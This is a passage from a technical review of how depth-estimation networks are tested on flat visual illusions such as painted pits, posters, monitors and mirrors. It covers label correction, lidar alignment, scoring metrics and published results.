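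The third step works because the equation of a plane, αX + βY + γZ + δ = 0, becomes linear in x, y and 1/Z when divided by Z. Disparity is 1/Z multiplied by the focal length f and the camera separation B, so it is linear in x and y as well:

d = a·x + b·y + c, where a = −Bα/δ, b = −Bβ/δ and c = −fBγ/δ

The disparity of a flat surface therefore changes at a constant rate across the image. The formula fails only if δ = 0, when the plane passes through the camera and appears edge-on. Counting pixel columns u and rows v from the corner of the image instead of its centre changes only c.

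The web videos come without f or B, but the fit does not need them because a, b and c absorb both. The unknown scale and shift of a relative prediction do not matter at this step either. Ordinary depth would be much less convenient to fit because it equals fB/(ax + by + c), which changes at a varying rate across a tilted surface.

### A worked correction

Suppose the support region around a painted hole contains three points, written as column, row and disparity: (0, 0, 10), (100, 0, 12) and (0, 100, 10). Moving 100 columns to the right adds 2 px of disparity, and moving 100 rows down adds nothing. The plane is

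d = 10 + 0.02u

At column 50 and row 50, inside the painted hole, the network predicted a disparity of 4 px. The plane gives 10 + 0.02 × 50 = 11 px, which replaces the prediction. For a stereo camera with a focal length of 700 pixels and lenses 63 mm apart, the predicted disparity puts the bottom of the hole 11 m away, while the corrected disparity puts the surface 4 m away.

Real support regions contain thousands of points, and some of them are wrong. The outline might take in three more points, two on the same surface at (200, 0, 14) and (200, 100, 14), and one on the toe of a shoe at (100, 100, 20). An ordinary least-squares plane fitted to all six points then gives 12.3 px at the centre of the hole, because the shoe point pulls the plane upwards. RANSAC avoids this by trying planes through random sets of three points. The plane d = 10 + 0.02u passes through five of the six points, and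 no plane that includes the shoe point passes through more than four. RANSAC therefore keeps the five, and the corrected value stays at 11 px. Yao and colleagues then refit the plane to all the points RANSAC kept.

### When the surroundings lie on a different plane

The correction is accurate only to the extent that the picture and its support region share a plane. Paint on a road and a poster glued to a wall meet this condition almost exactly, but a monitor on a desk does not. If a screen stands at 1.9 m, 10 cm in front of a wall, and the annotator marks the wall as support, the plane puts the screen at 2 m. With the stereo camera from the worked example, the label is then 1.2 px too low, and nothing in the frame reveals the mistake.

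Karim, Samin and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Less Than Meets the Eye*. To decide whether a surface was flat, they fitted a plane to a 24-pixel ring around each picture. When a monitor filled most of the frame, the ring fell on the wall behind it, so the fitted plane was behind the screen. Annotators who choose the support region by hand can avoid this by clicking on the monitor's bezel (the rim around the screen), if it is wide enough to fit a plane to.

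A narrow support region causes errors even when it lies on the right surface. A slope error of 0.01 px of disparity per pixel adds up to only 0.2 px across a strip 20 pixels wide, which is too small to notice, but it grows to 3 px when extended 300 pixels into the picture. Support on two or more sides of the picture limits this error.

The support region's disparities are also predictions. If a painted pit also distorts the network's predictions for the asphalt around it, RANSAC fits a plane to the wrong values. RANSAC can reject a minority of bad points, but it can't correct a region that is consistently wrong. Outside the illusion and support regions, the depth labels are the output of Depth Anything V2, including any errors. Using these labels to rank one-image estimators would favour Depth Anything V2 and related models. Yao and colleagues avoided that by using the videos for training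 and measuring performance on their own recordings.

### Making the second photograph

A two-image estimator needs a pair of photographs, but a web video supplies only one view at a time. Yao and colleagues treated each frame as the left photograph and made the right one by shifting its pixels. A pixel at column u with disparity d moves to

u′ = u − s·d

The scale s is needed because the predicted disparities have no unit. The software searches for the value of s that keeps 90% of the pixels inside the frame, and limits the largest shift to a quarter of the image's width. With s = 1, the pixel at column 50 in the painted hole moves with the rest of the road surface, to column 39. Without the correction, it would move only to column 46, as if it were at the bottom of a real hole.

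When two pixels land in the same place, the software keeps the one with the larger disparity, because it is nearer and would hide the other. The shifting also leaves gaps where a camera on the right would have seen something hidden from the left one. An image-completion network fills those gaps with plausible content.

The label and the right photograph come from the same disparity map, so they agree even where the map is wrong about the scene. If a monitor's label is 1.2 px too low, the monitor in the right photograph is also shifted 1.2 px too little. This error is fairly harmless when training a two-image network, which learns to match points, because the label still describes the match correctly. A one-image network, however, learns the wrong depth for that monitor.

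This agreement makes synthetic pairs a poor test of two-image estimators. In a real pair, glare on a glossy poster appears in a different place in each photograph, the sensors differ in noise and exposure, and the alignment is never perfect. Synthetic pairs made by shifting pixels have none of these effects. A method that matches them well might still perform poorly on real stereo photographs of the same poster.

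### Mirrors need two sets of depths

For a printed picture of a corridor, the same disparity map can serve as the label and be used to generate the right photograph, because everything on the paper shifts with the paper. In a mirror, however, a reflected chair shifts between the two photographs as though it stood behind the glass, so the right photograph has to be generated from the disparity of the reflected scene, while the label has to give the disparity of the glass. Depth Anything V2 may return the depth of either the reflected scene or the glass for a given mirror, and Yao and colleagues had no way to control which.

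They also found few suitable videos of mirrors on the web, so they made 234 short ones with the video generators Sora, Kling and HunyuanVideo, and kept 2,382 frames after checking them by hand. A reconstruction program, InstantSplat, then estimated the 3D geometry from several frames of each video and rendered the view from a second camera. To make the labels, the team again marked regions, fitted planes and cleaned up the result.

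Generated mirror scenes are an unreliable source of labels because nothing forces a video generator to obey optics. Yao and colleagues report that very detailed prompts often produced physically unrealistic scenes, that moving objects did not stay synchronized with their reflections, and that complicated layouts produced reflections that did not match the room. They therefore used static scenes, simple descriptions and a slowly panning camera. This reduces the visible errors, but a reflection that is slightly too small or off to one side would probably pass a manual check. A network trained on such frames may learn what mirrors look like without learning exactly how reflections shift.

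### Measuring depth with a lidar

For the real test set, Yao and colleagues used a ZED Mini stereo camera and a RealSense L515, a lidar that produces depth maps. MonoTrap's depth also comes from an L515. The picture has little effect on the laser's reading, as with Rober's painted wall.

The lidar and the camera sit in slightly different places, however, and a lidar depth map does not line up with the photograph. Suppose the lidar is 5 cm to the right of the left camera and points the same way. A surface straight ahead of the lidar at 2 m appears 700 × 0.05 / 2 = 17.5 pixels to the right of the photograph's centre. A surface at 6 m appears only 5.8 pixels to the right. No single shift of the depth map can line up both, so each point has to make the trip through three dimensions:

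P_lidar = Z · K_lidar⁻¹ · [u, v, 1]

P_camera = R · P_lidar + T

[u′, v′, 1] = K_camera · P_camera / Z_camera

The first line turns a lidar pixel with depth Z into a 3D point, using a matrix K that holds the lidar's focal length and image centre. The second line converts that point to the camera's coordinates with a rotation R and an offset T. The third line projects it into the photograph. Yao and colleagues fixed the lidar and camera rigidly together and obtained R and T by photographing a checkerboard from different angles and distances.

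The L515 has a lower resolution than the camera, so its projected points leave gaps between them. Near the edge of an object, a distant point can show through a gap and give a foreground pixel the depth of the background. To prevent this, the team enlarged the lidar's depth map three times before projecting it. When several points landed on one pixel, they kept the nearest. They then used interpolation to fill the small holes that remained.

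Interpolated values are guesses, so the team also projected every depth in the photograph back into the lidar's view and deleted it if the lidar had no reading there or a clearly different one. They then removed isolated outliers with a median filter and converted the depths to disparities.

Lidar works well on paper and paint but badly on mirrors and glass, where the laser bounces off or passes through. Bartolomei and colleagues give this as one reason such surfaces are rare in stereo datasets. The real-world test set of Yao and colleagues contains no mirrors or holograms. For mirrors they used Booster, an existing set of stereo photographs of shiny and transparent objects. Another solution is to mark the plane of each mirror by hand, as people did for the Mirror3D dataset. Karim and colleagues used 123 frames from Mirror3D, but the frames lack the camera movement that their method needs.

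Nguyen and colleagues describe the recordings as small scenes on table tops and indoor walls. Karim and colleagues sorted 455 of the photographs into printed sheets on a table, posters beside an object, monitors within the frame and monitors filling the frame. None of these categories resembles a pit painted on a pavement, and MonoTrap is also an indoor set. None of the three sets therefore has measured depth for street art, the most striking kind of illusion.

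### An error of three pixels in a released reference

Measured depth can also be wrong, and people are less likely to question it than a prediction. Karim and colleagues tested whether the reference disparities in the real test set were flat where the pictures were flat. They accepted an image only if a plane fitted with RANSAC lay within 1 px of at least 90% of the reference disparities in the illusion region. Of the 455 photographs, 405 passed: 88 of 104 sheets, 119 of 153 posters and all 99 in each of the two monitor categories.

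A check that used an ordinary least-squares fit, scored on all pixels, would have rejected every photograph of a monitor filling the frame because of a few bad pixels along the monitor's edge.

The reference nevertheless had a serious error in one of the monitor categories. Karim and colleagues compared the reference with the disparity obtained by matching the two photographs. In the category where the monitor stood within the frame, the reference disparity was about 2.9 px too large in every image, which placed the screen too near. With a focal length of 700 pixels and a separation of 63 mm, the reference would place a screen that is 2 m away at 1.77 m.

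The flatness check could not detect this error because the error was a tilted plane, and adding one plane to another gives a third plane, which passes the check.

The reference map sat 35 to 40 pixels too high or too low against the photograph, and the offset was identical across all six videos in the category. The motionless bezel showed the same offset as the video, so the cause was probably not that the devices recorded the moving screen at slightly different moments. This suggests that the lidar map was misaligned with the camera image, though the evidence does not settle it. With a focal length of 700 pixels, a tilt of only 3 degrees between the lidar and the camera would shift the map by 37 pixels.

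An offset this large can change a test's result. According to Karim and colleagues, it exceeded an estimator's typical error outside the screen, so an estimator that placed the screen exactly where the stereo photographs do would usually have counted as fooled. If these 99 images are among the 617 test frames and every frame counts equally, a perfect estimator would show a mean error of about 0.5 px across the whole test set, and about 16% of its pixels would appear wrong by more than 2 px.

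To repair the reference, Karim and colleagues computed new disparities from the stereo pairs. Their matching program compares small patches of the two photographs and keeps a match only if searching from left to right and from right to left gives the same result. They fixed its settings in advance and tested it on the photographs of monitors filling the frame, where the released reference agreed with the stereo pairs. They would accept the program if, on average, at least 85% of its disparities came within 1 px of that reference, and 87.2% did. With the rebuilt reference, 98 of the 99 photographs in the faulty category pass the flatness check, which brings the total to 404.

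The matching program produced values for only 30% of the pixels in the category used to validate it, and Karim and colleagues left the other pixels empty instead of interpolating. Because the rebuilt reference also comes from stereo matching, it can no longer independently test stereo methods on those images, but this doesn't affect tests of one-image estimators.

Anyone using lidar depth can easily check for the same fault by finding some well-textured points on the carrier surface in both photographs of the pair, computing their disparities and comparing them with the reference. A few points per scene would have revealed an offset of 2.9 px.

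### Testing without measured depth

Nguyen and colleagues did without measured depth so they could include scenes that are hard to visit with a lidar. Their outlines mark surfaces that are flat or gently curved, which is enough to tell whether an estimator predicts bumps or holes where there are none. The paired crops allow a further check, since a patch of pavement should have the same shape in the crop as in the full photograph. Neither check needs a depth sensor, so both can use old photographs taken by strangers.

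Neither check can show whether the surface is at the right distance. An estimator that predicts a perfectly flat road 30 m away passes both even if the road is 3 m away. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their curvature scores do not guarantee absolute scale. A robot that must stop before a painted wall needs the right distance, so at least some test scenes need measured depth.

An estimator that returned a flat surface for everything would get a perfect score on a set that contains only flat pictures, with or without a lidar, but a vehicle relying on it could drive into a real pit. Nguyen and colleagues say they have not yet tested potholes, kerbs or speed bumps. Karim and colleagues tested scenes without panels or mirrors only in simulation. A tester can fill this gap by photographing real holes, steps and doorways under the same conditions as the painted ones, and by including the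 painted surfaces with no picture on them.

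## Scoring a depth map on a flat picture

To score an estimator, a tester compares its depth map with the true depth of the carrier surface inside an outline of the illusion region. The choice of formula matters more here than on ordinary scenes. A prediction can get a perfect score on one standard measure and fail at every pixel on another, and a poor choice of scale and shift can double the error.

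### Standard error measures

Let d and d* be the predicted and true disparities at a pixel, Z and Z* the predicted and true depths there, and n the number of pixels.

- End-point error: EPE = (1/n) Σ |d − d*|, in pixels
- bad-x = percentage of pixels with |d − d*| > x
- Absolute relative error: AbsRel = (1/n) Σ |Z − Z*| / Z*
- Root-mean-square error: RMSE = √((1/n) Σ (Z − Z*)²), in metres
- Threshold accuracy: δ1 = percentage of pixels with max(Z/Z*, Z*/Z) < 1.25

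Higher is better for δ1, and lower is better for the rest. Yao and colleagues report all five on their real test set.

Suppose a poster hangs 2 m from a stereo camera with a focal length of 700 pixels and lenses 63 mm apart, so its true disparity is 22.05 pixels. The table shows the scores for three wrong predictions for the poster.

| Prediction for the poster | EPE | bad-2 | bad-3 | AbsRel | δ1 |
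|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, at 2.3 m | 2.9 px | 100% | 0% | 15% | 100% |
| Flat, at 3 m | 7.35 px | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Half the pixels correct, half at 6 m | 7.35 px | 50% | 50% | 100% | 50% |

The flat wall at 3 m and the half-correct map have the same EPE, although only the half-correct map contains a false opening. That map scores best of the three on bad-2. Every pixel of the wall at 2.3 m passes δ1 but fails bad-2.

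The measures also conflict on real photographs. On the test set of Yao and colleagues, Depth Anything V2 has a δ1 of 92.86%, although 61.45% of its pixels differ from the reference disparity by more than 2 px. Marigold has a larger EPE than Depth Pro (21.16 px against 12.26 px) but a lower bad-2 (65.67% against 87.08%), probably because a minority of very large errors raises its mean error.

Disparity errors become less informative with distance. With this camera, a painted wall 20 m away has a disparity of 2.2 px, so an estimator that predicts open road to the horizon is wrong by at most 2.2 px and passes bad-3 on every pixel. AbsRel and δ1 detect this error. At close range, bad-x is stricter, but x should be larger than the reference's own error. The 2.9 px offset in one of the monitor categories would make a perfect estimator fail bad-2 but pass bad-3 on most pixels.

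AbsRel cannot exceed 100% for a pixel predicted too near, but it has no upper limit for one predicted too far, so a few pixels with enormous predicted depths can dominate the mean. Reporting the median as well shows whether this has happened.

None of the five measures records whether an estimated distance is too long or too short. A robot that overestimates its distance from a wall may hit it, and one that underestimates the distance may stop unnecessarily. A tester should count the two kinds of error separately.

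Averaging over the whole photograph can hide the illusion. If a poster covers 2% of the pixels and the estimator places it at twice its true distance, the whole-image AbsRel rises by only 2 percentage points. Any of these measures should therefore have one value for the illusion region and another for the surroundings.

### The fooled share

Karim and colleagues count an estimator as fooled by a photograph if its median relative error is larger inside the illusion region than outside it. The fooled share is the percentage of images on which this happens. Comparing the two regions makes some allowance for estimators that are inaccurate everywhere, since a network whose depth estimates are off by 20% across a whole room should not automatically count as fooled by a poster in it.

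The label doesn't record how large the error is. An estimator with a 2.1% error inside and a 2.0% error outside counts as fooled, just like one with a 200% error inside. The median can also miss a partial failure. If the far end of a printed corridor covers 40% of the poster and the estimator gets only that part wrong, the median comes from the correct pixels.

A more serious difficulty is that even a harmless picture would produce some fooled results. If the region were no easier or harder than the rest of the photograph, its error would exceed the error outside in about half the images by chance. Karim and colleagues found an average fooled share of 33.4% across twelve networks on 404 photographs. This doesn't show that the pictures caused a third of the results. They may also have done harm even though the share is below 50%, because a flat panel close to the camera may be easier than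 a cluttered background. A tester can settle this by photographing the same surface without the picture and comparing the two fooled shares.

In the same study's mirror photographs, the "fooled" label tracks a particular mistake only loosely. On average, the networks counted as fooled on 69.1% of 123 frames but placed the surface behind the glass, the mistake a mirror should cause, on only 36.9%. In at least 32% of cases, then, a network counted as fooled without making that mistake. Karim and colleagues describe the label as operational and say that it does not identify a mechanism.

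### Alignment must exclude the illusion region

Including the illusion's pixels when fitting the scale and shift of a relative depth map biases the fit toward the wrong answer.

For example, three pixels outside the illusion region might have predictions of 1, 2 and 3 and true disparities of 10, 20 and 30 px. A scale of 10 and a shift of 0 fit them exactly. Applying the same scale and shift to a pixel inside the region with a prediction of 0.5 gives a disparity of 5 px. The true disparity there is 20 px, so the estimator is wrong by 15 px and has placed the poster much too far away.

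If the tester fits all four pixels by least squares instead, the best line is 5.42 × prediction + 11.19:

| Pixel | Prediction | True disparity | Error, fit outside only | Error, fit on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside | 1 | 10 px | 0 px | 6.6 px |
| Outside | 2 | 20 px | 0 px | 2.0 px |
| Outside | 3 | 30 px | 0 px | 2.5 px |
| Inside | 0.5 | 20 px | 15 px | 6.1 px |

The error on the poster has fallen by more than half, and the three correct pixels now look wrong, although the estimator's output has not changed.

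A larger picture makes this worse. If four pixels inside the region have the same prediction of 0.5 and the same true disparity of 20 px, the fit on all seven pixels leaves an error of only 2.2 px on the poster, or 11% of its disparity, and the median relative error outside rises to about 15%. The estimator then no longer counts as fooled under the definition of the fooled share, although the correct fit gives it an error of 75% on the poster and none elsewhere.

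The whole-image average doesn't reliably reveal the problem either. In the four-pixel example, including the illusion in the fit raises the mean relative error in disparity from 19% to 29% but lowers AbsRel, which measures relative error in depth, from 75% to 26%.

Karim and colleagues avoid the problem by fitting scale and shift outside the outline and applying them inside it. This works only if the surroundings contain a range of depths. If everything outside the poster is one wall facing the camera, the predictions there are nearly identical, and small errors can change the fitted scale a lot. The depth of a screen that stands in front of everything else also lies outside the fitted range. If a crop shows only the picture, there is nothing outside it to fit.

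### Robust alignment on MonoTrap

RANSAC partly solves the problem when a test set has no outlines. In the four-pixel example, it finds the correct line because three of the four points lie on it. In the seven-pixel example, it fails because a line through the four poster pixels and any one outside pixel passes through five points, and the correct line through only three.

Bartolomei and colleagues aligned each prediction for MonoTrap, their set of 26 staged scenes, to the measured depth by least squares, the usual method. They then repeated the alignment with RANSAC because they expected the illusions to distort the least-squares fit.

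| Estimator | Fit | AbsRel | RMSE | Pixels within a factor of 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 | least squares | 53.46% | 0.36 m | 15.21% |
| Depth Anything V2 | RANSAC | 27.92% | 0.27 m | 19.43% |
| Depth Pro | least squares | 47.77% | 0.32 m | 21.90% |
| Depth Pro | RANSAC | 20.82% | 0.22 m | 22.88% |

Robust fitting cut AbsRel by about half for both estimators. Much of the error in the first fit therefore came from the choice of scale and shift, so AbsRel values are hard to compare between studies that used different fits. The last column barely changed. The estimators still looked inaccurate, with more than three quarters of the pixels wrong by more than about 5% under either fit. The percentages in that column are not comparable with δ1 elsewhere because they use a limit of 1.05 instead of the usual 1.25.

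Yao and colleagues describe the scale and shift values used for their aligned results as globally shared and computed from the true depth. If the fit for those values included the illusion pixels, it distorted the errors in the aligned results.

Even a correct alignment gives the estimator information that a robot would not have. On the same test set, Depth Pro's AbsRel was 0.28 when scored directly in metres and 0.09 after alignment to the true depth. The aligned score measures how well it recovered the shape of the scene, while the direct score is closer to the error a robot would encounter. For estimators that return depth in metres, a tester should report both.

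The quantity to fit also depends on the model's output. Depth Anything V2 returns relative inverse depth, which is linear in disparity, so its scale and shift should be fitted in disparity. Marigold returns relative depth, so a tester should fit its output to depth, then convert the result to disparity. Taking the inverse before correcting the unknown shift distorts the values in a way that no later scale and shift can correct. Depth in metres has no unknown shift, so it can be converted to inverse depth before fitting, as Karim and colleagues do.

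### Scoring without measured depth

For 3D-Mirage, which has no measured depth, Nguyen and colleagues designed two scores. The Deviation Composite Score (DCS) measures how sharply the predicted surface bends inside the outline. The Confusion Composite Score (CCS) measures how much the amount of bending changes between the full photograph and a crop. They computed the scores as follows:

1. Run the estimator on the full photograph and on the crop.
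2. Cut the crop's area out of the full-view depth map and resize it, so that both maps cover the same pixels.
3. Rescale each map by the range between its 1st and 99th percentiles inside the illusion region.
4. At each pixel, compute the size of the second difference, which for three neighbouring values a, b and c is a − 2b + c.
5. For each map, add up the largest 10% of these values inside the region to get t. Average the largest 90% to get μ.
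6. Combine the results over all photographs.

The second difference is zero on a flat or evenly sloping map. For example, the values 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 give 0.2 − 0.6 + 0.4 = 0. If the middle value is 0.5, the result is −0.4, and its size, 0.4, indicates a bump or a crease.

For DCS, each pair of maps becomes a point with coordinates t_full and t_crop. The score adds the distance of the average point from zero to the average distance of the individual points:

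DCS = ‖mean of (t_full, t_crop)‖ + mean of ‖(t_full, t_crop)‖

If two photographs give the points (30, 40) and (60, 80), their distances from zero are 50 and 100, which average 75. The average point, (45, 60), is also 75 from zero, so DCS, the sum of these two terms, is 150. The terms are usually close because t is never negative. For the large version of Depth Anything V2 they are 488.8 and 505.8, so DCS is roughly twice the average distance.

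CCS uses the difference in average bending:

CCS = (|mean of (μ_full − μ_crop)| + mean of |μ_full − μ_crop|) / √2

Differences of +0.2 and −0.2 cancel in the first term but not in the second. The first term therefore responds to a consistent change when the surroundings disappear, and the second also responds to changes that vary from photograph to photograph.

### Evidence that the scores respond to illusions

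To check that the scores measure more than image noise or cropping, Nguyen and colleagues used an image generator to replace each illusion in four scenes, with 16 crops, with a plausible ordinary surface. The scores mentioned earlier, about 54 for the edited pictures and 861 for the originals, are DCS values. CCS was also higher for the originals, but by a smaller factor, at 0.00074 compared with 0.00014 for the edited pictures.

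The gap in DCS is large, but four scenes are a small sample, and the editing removed the painting's strong edges and contrast along with its perspective. A network that predicted relief for any bold pattern would also have produced a gap. The shuffled print suggested earlier would be a better control, because it keeps the contrast but not the depicted scene.

The control also shows that an ordinary surface does not score zero, so a DCS far below 54 could mean that the estimator has lost fine detail. This is only a rough guide, because t is a sum and grows with the number of pixels in the region. DCS values are comparable only when they come from the same photographs at the same resolution.

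### How a bad depth map can get a good score

A smooth surface can get a good DCS even when it is in the wrong place. Nguyen and colleagues found this in the outdoor versions of Depth Anything V2 that return depth in metres. The largest version had a DCS of 1,085, against 1,384 and 1,439 for the two smaller ones (lower is better), but they report that the better score often came with a worse result. In confusing scenes, the large version filled the illusion with a smooth patch that matched neither the picture nor the real ground.

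DCS also depends on how sharp a false edge is. If a rescaled depth map jumps from 0 to 1 between neighbouring pixels, the second differences on either side each have a size of 1, for a total of 2. If the same change takes ten equal steps, the total is 0.2. A blurred false pit can therefore score far better than a crisp one of the same depth. The large version of the first Depth Anything scored 495, and the large version of its successor scored 995. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the newer network's sharper output explains at least part of the gap.

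Rescaling also removes the size of the relief. On a wall facing the camera, a groove 1 cm deep and a corridor several metres deep get the same DCS if their disparity maps have the same shape. If the predicted wall is flat apart from tiny numerical noise, rescaling stretches that noise to the full range, unless the software sets a minimum range.

CCS has a different weakness, because it compares the average amount of bending, not the surfaces. An estimator can get a perfect score by predicting the same false pit in both views. It can also get one by predicting a pit in the full photograph and a mound of the same shape in the crop, since their second differences are equal in size.

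The most damaging example comes from the same study, where Nguyen and colleagues compared their own way of retraining Depth Anything V2 with simpler ones. One of these was naive retraining of the model's encoder, the part that extracts features from the photograph.

| Measure | Nguyen and colleagues' method | Naively retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| DCS, lower is better | 58.64 | 27.85 |
| CCS, lower is better | 0.00019 | 0.00009 |
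| DA-2K accuracy, higher is better | 96.08% | 58.51% |
| EPE on the 3D-Visual-Illusion test set | 1.75 px | 7.63 px |

DA-2K tests whether an estimator can tell which of two points in an ordinary photograph is nearer. Guessing would score about 50%, so the naively retrained network's result means it had lost most of its ability to order points by depth. It still had the better DCS and CCS. Comparison with the measured depth in the 3D-Visual-Illusion set showed that it failed on illusions too. Nguyen and colleagues say their scores should complement measured depth and ordinary benchmarks, and these results support that recommendation.

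### Slanted surfaces and outputs in metres

When a flat pavement is seen at an angle, its disparity changes linearly across the image, but its depth does not. For example, if three evenly spaced rows have disparities of 20, 15 and 10 px, the second difference in disparity is zero. With the stereo camera used for the poster example, the depths are 2.21, 2.94 and 4.41 m, and their second difference is about 0.74 m. The pavement would therefore appear bent even if an estimator returned the correct depth in metres.

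The formulas for DCS and CCS apply the second difference to the estimator's output without converting it first. Depth Anything V2's relative version returns inverse depth, while estimators such as Depth Pro and ZoeDepth return metres. Before comparing their scores, a tester should check whether the scoring code converts metres to inverse depth.

The error is probably small for most scenes. On a square patch of pavement whose disparity falls evenly from 20 to 10 px, the second differences of the rescaled depth add up to about 1.5. If the patch continues to a disparity of 1 px, close to the horizon, they add up to about 20. A sum of 1.5 is negligible next to the average distance of 506 for Depth Anything V2's large version, so the missing conversion can't explain scores in the hundreds. But 20 is comparable to the average distance of 30 for Nguyen and colleagues' retrained network, and could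 change the ranking of the best estimators.

### Which measures to report

A tester can distinguish a false pit from a flat wall at the wrong distance by fitting a plane to the aligned disparities inside the illusion region, using a separate plane for each real surface. No single number can make this distinction. The spread of the predictions around the plane measures the false relief in pixels, and the difference between the plane and the true surface measures the error in position or tilt. In the poster example, both flat predictions have a position error but no false relief, while the half-correct map has both.

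For a test set with measured depth, a useful report would contain:

- the median relative depth error and AbsRel inside the illusion region, with the same values outside it, after a fit that excludes the region
- the relief and position errors from the plane fit, with separate counts of surfaces placed too near and too far
- bad-x inside the region, with x larger than the error of the reference, and δ1 for distant surfaces
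- the fooled share with the picture present and with it removed
- for estimators that return metres, the errors without any alignment

Averaging within each scene before averaging across scenes keeps a long video from dominating the result. Without measured depth, DCS and CCS can help find photographs worth examining, provided the tester converts all outputs to inverse depth and inspects both the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring maps.

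Either kind of test also needs an ordinary depth benchmark, besides the real holes and steps that expose an estimator that flattens everything.

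## Testing estimators that use one image

Every one-image estimator in the published tests misjudges the depth of some flat pictures. The frequency and size of these errors depend heavily on the scoring method, and also on the kind of picture and how much of its surroundings the photograph includes.

### Distance errors on measured surfaces

Yao and colleagues ran one-image estimators on their own recordings of paintings, printed pictures and screens, for which they had lidar depth. Besides estimators introduced earlier, they included Metric3D, which estimates depth in metres. Nguyen and colleagues reprint the results and say they cover only the illusion regions.

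| Estimator | Aligned to true depth | EPE | bad-2 | AbsRel | δ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2, relative | not marked | 5.81 px | 61.45% | 14% | 92.86% |
| Marigold | not marked | 21.16 px | 65.67% | 45% | 63.65% |
| Depth Anything V2, metres | no | 16.24 px | 92.53% | 52% | 48.75% |
| Depth Anything V2, metres | yes | 5.23 px | 56.82% | 17% | 93.70% |
| Metric3D | no | 12.46 px | 94.11% | 34% | 48.97% |
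| Metric3D | yes | 5.70 px | 66.26% | 17% | 94.80% |
| Depth Pro | no | 12.26 px | 87.08% | 28% | 65.92% |
| Depth Pro | yes | 4.36 px | 44.98% | 9% | 93.83% |

Relative depth has no unit, so the first two rows must also include some fitted scale and shift. Depth Anything V2's error of 5.81 px is therefore best compared with the aligned rows, where Depth Pro has the smallest error.

Alignment removes 54% to 68% of the end-point error of the three estimators that return depth in metres. Much of their raw error therefore probably came from a wrong overall distance rather than false relief. However, a fit that includes the illusion's pixels can also remove some of the error the illusion causes.

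Estimators make the same kind of mistake on photographs that contain no illusion. In *What the Averages Hide*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested 11 networks that estimate depth in metres on 4,406 photographs of everyday scenes. They counted a photograph as a failure if fewer than half its pixels came within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. Even the best set-up failed on 7.7% of photographs. In 78.8% of all failures, the network got the shape of the scene right and only the scale wrong. If a network misjudges the distance to a poster, testing it on the bare wall would help show whether the picture caused the error.

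Jiang and colleagues also tested 11 networks on four recordings of flat printed patterns. In 43 of the 44 combinations of network and recording, the network consistently placed the surface too near, whereas a printed corridor should make a wall seem too far away. They had no matching recordings without the patterns and claim only a correlation. The cause could instead be a lack of familiar objects. In pairs of recordings of the same table, with and without objects on it, the objects reduced the average scale error of 10 of the 11 networks.

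The bad-2 figures look worse than they are, because 2 px is a small error at close range. Yao and colleagues report an AbsRel of 14% and an RMSE of 0.15 m for Depth Anything V2, which suggests that the surfaces were about 1 m from the camera. For the stereo camera in the earlier examples, a surface at 1 m has a disparity of 44 pixels, so 2 px corresponds to an error of about 4.5 cm. Good estimators have mean errors of 3% to 5% in ordinary rooms, so many pixels of ordinary furniture would fail bad-2 as well. On Booster, the set of photographs with shiny and transparent objects, Depth Anything V2 failed bad-2 on 47.25% of the pixels on non-transparent surfaces.

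AbsRel gives a better idea of how large the errors are. After alignment, Depth Pro has a mean error of 9% on the illusions, about twice its 4.2% on the indoor set NYUv2. But the two tests differ in scenes and alignment, and Yao and colleagues did not photograph the same surfaces without the pictures, so it is unknown how much of the increase the pictures caused.

### False relief across model families

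Nguyen and colleagues scored 17 released models on 3D-Mirage, which has no measured depth, for false relief (DCS) and sensitivity to cropping (CCS). Lower scores are better for both.

| Models | DCS | CCS × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything, first version, three sizes | 460–495 | 0.60–0.68 |
| ZoeDepth | 589 | 1.51 |
| Depth Pro | 649 | 1.60 |
| MiDaS | 670 | 0.92 |
| Depth Anything V2, indoor, metres, three sizes | 707–840 | 2.3–2.9 |
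| Depth Anything V2, relative, three sizes | 881–1,007 | 1.4–1.5 |
| Depth Anything V2, outdoor, metres, three sizes | 1,085–1,439 | 3.9–6.2 |
| Marigold | 1,427 | 4.7 |
| DepthFM | 2,083 | 10.1 |

The two networks built on image generators, Marigold and DepthFM, rank at or near the bottom. This may be because image generators learn an especially strong tendency to turn patterns into scenes, or because their output is sharper or noisier, which DCS also penalises. Run settings also affect the score. When Nguyen and colleagues ran Marigold in a single step in a later experiment, its DCS before any retraining was 2,009 instead of 1,427.

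The indoor versions of Depth Anything V2 score lower than the outdoor versions of the same size, even though about 80% of the scenes are outdoors. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that training on cluttered, varied rooms made the indoor versions rely on local detail. This is plausible, but the training data also differed in sensors and depth range, and only a controlled retraining could isolate the cause.

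In its depth maps, the medium-sized outdoor version often filled the illusion with a patch of constant depth, as if an upright obstacle stood on the pavement. When it ignored a painting, it often seemed to rely on a horizon or kerb at the side of the photograph. In scenes without the usual street layout, the outdoor versions sometimes produced incoherent noise.

### The same painted road with and without its surroundings

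Nguyen and colleagues' painted road isolates the effect of such surroundings. The asphalt and paint were the same in both images, but Depth Anything V2 predicted a flat road when the surrounding street was visible and solid obstacles when it wasn't.

Across the rest of the set, the predictions also tended to bend more sharply in the crops than in the full photographs, for every version of Depth Anything that Nguyen and colleagues plotted. The two terms of CCS are equal only if every pair changes in the same direction, so comparing them shows how consistent the change was. For the outdoor versions of Depth Anything V2, they agree to within about 0.1%. For the large relative version, the first term, in which opposite changes cancel, is 87% of the second, so only about 6% of the total change was in the opposite direction.

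Part of this change may come from resolution. The average crop covers 41% of the photograph, and the scoring code enlarges the full-view depth map to match the crop. If the network returns maps of the same size for both images, the enlargement stretches each side by about 1.6 times. This spreads a false edge over more pixels and lowers its second differences, even if the network predicted the same edge in both views. The edited scenes without illusions cannot rule this out, because they contain few false edges to blur. A tester could keep the resolution the same by covering the surroundings with plain grey instead of cropping them. The painted road remains good evidence, since blurring does not turn obstacles into a flat road.

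The surroundings matter because they contain most of the evidence that a picture is flat. A kerb that runs straight past an apparent pit, or a tyre mark that crosses it, is much more likely if the pit is painted than if it is real.

A network could get the full photograph right without using this evidence if it has learned that the ground between two kerbs is flat. The outdoor versions' reliance on horizons and kerbs suggests that it may have, and such a network could also mistake a real pit for flat ground. To find out which cue the network uses, a tester needs photographs of a real hole in the same kind of street, with and without its surroundings.

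### Twelve checkpoints on 404 photographs

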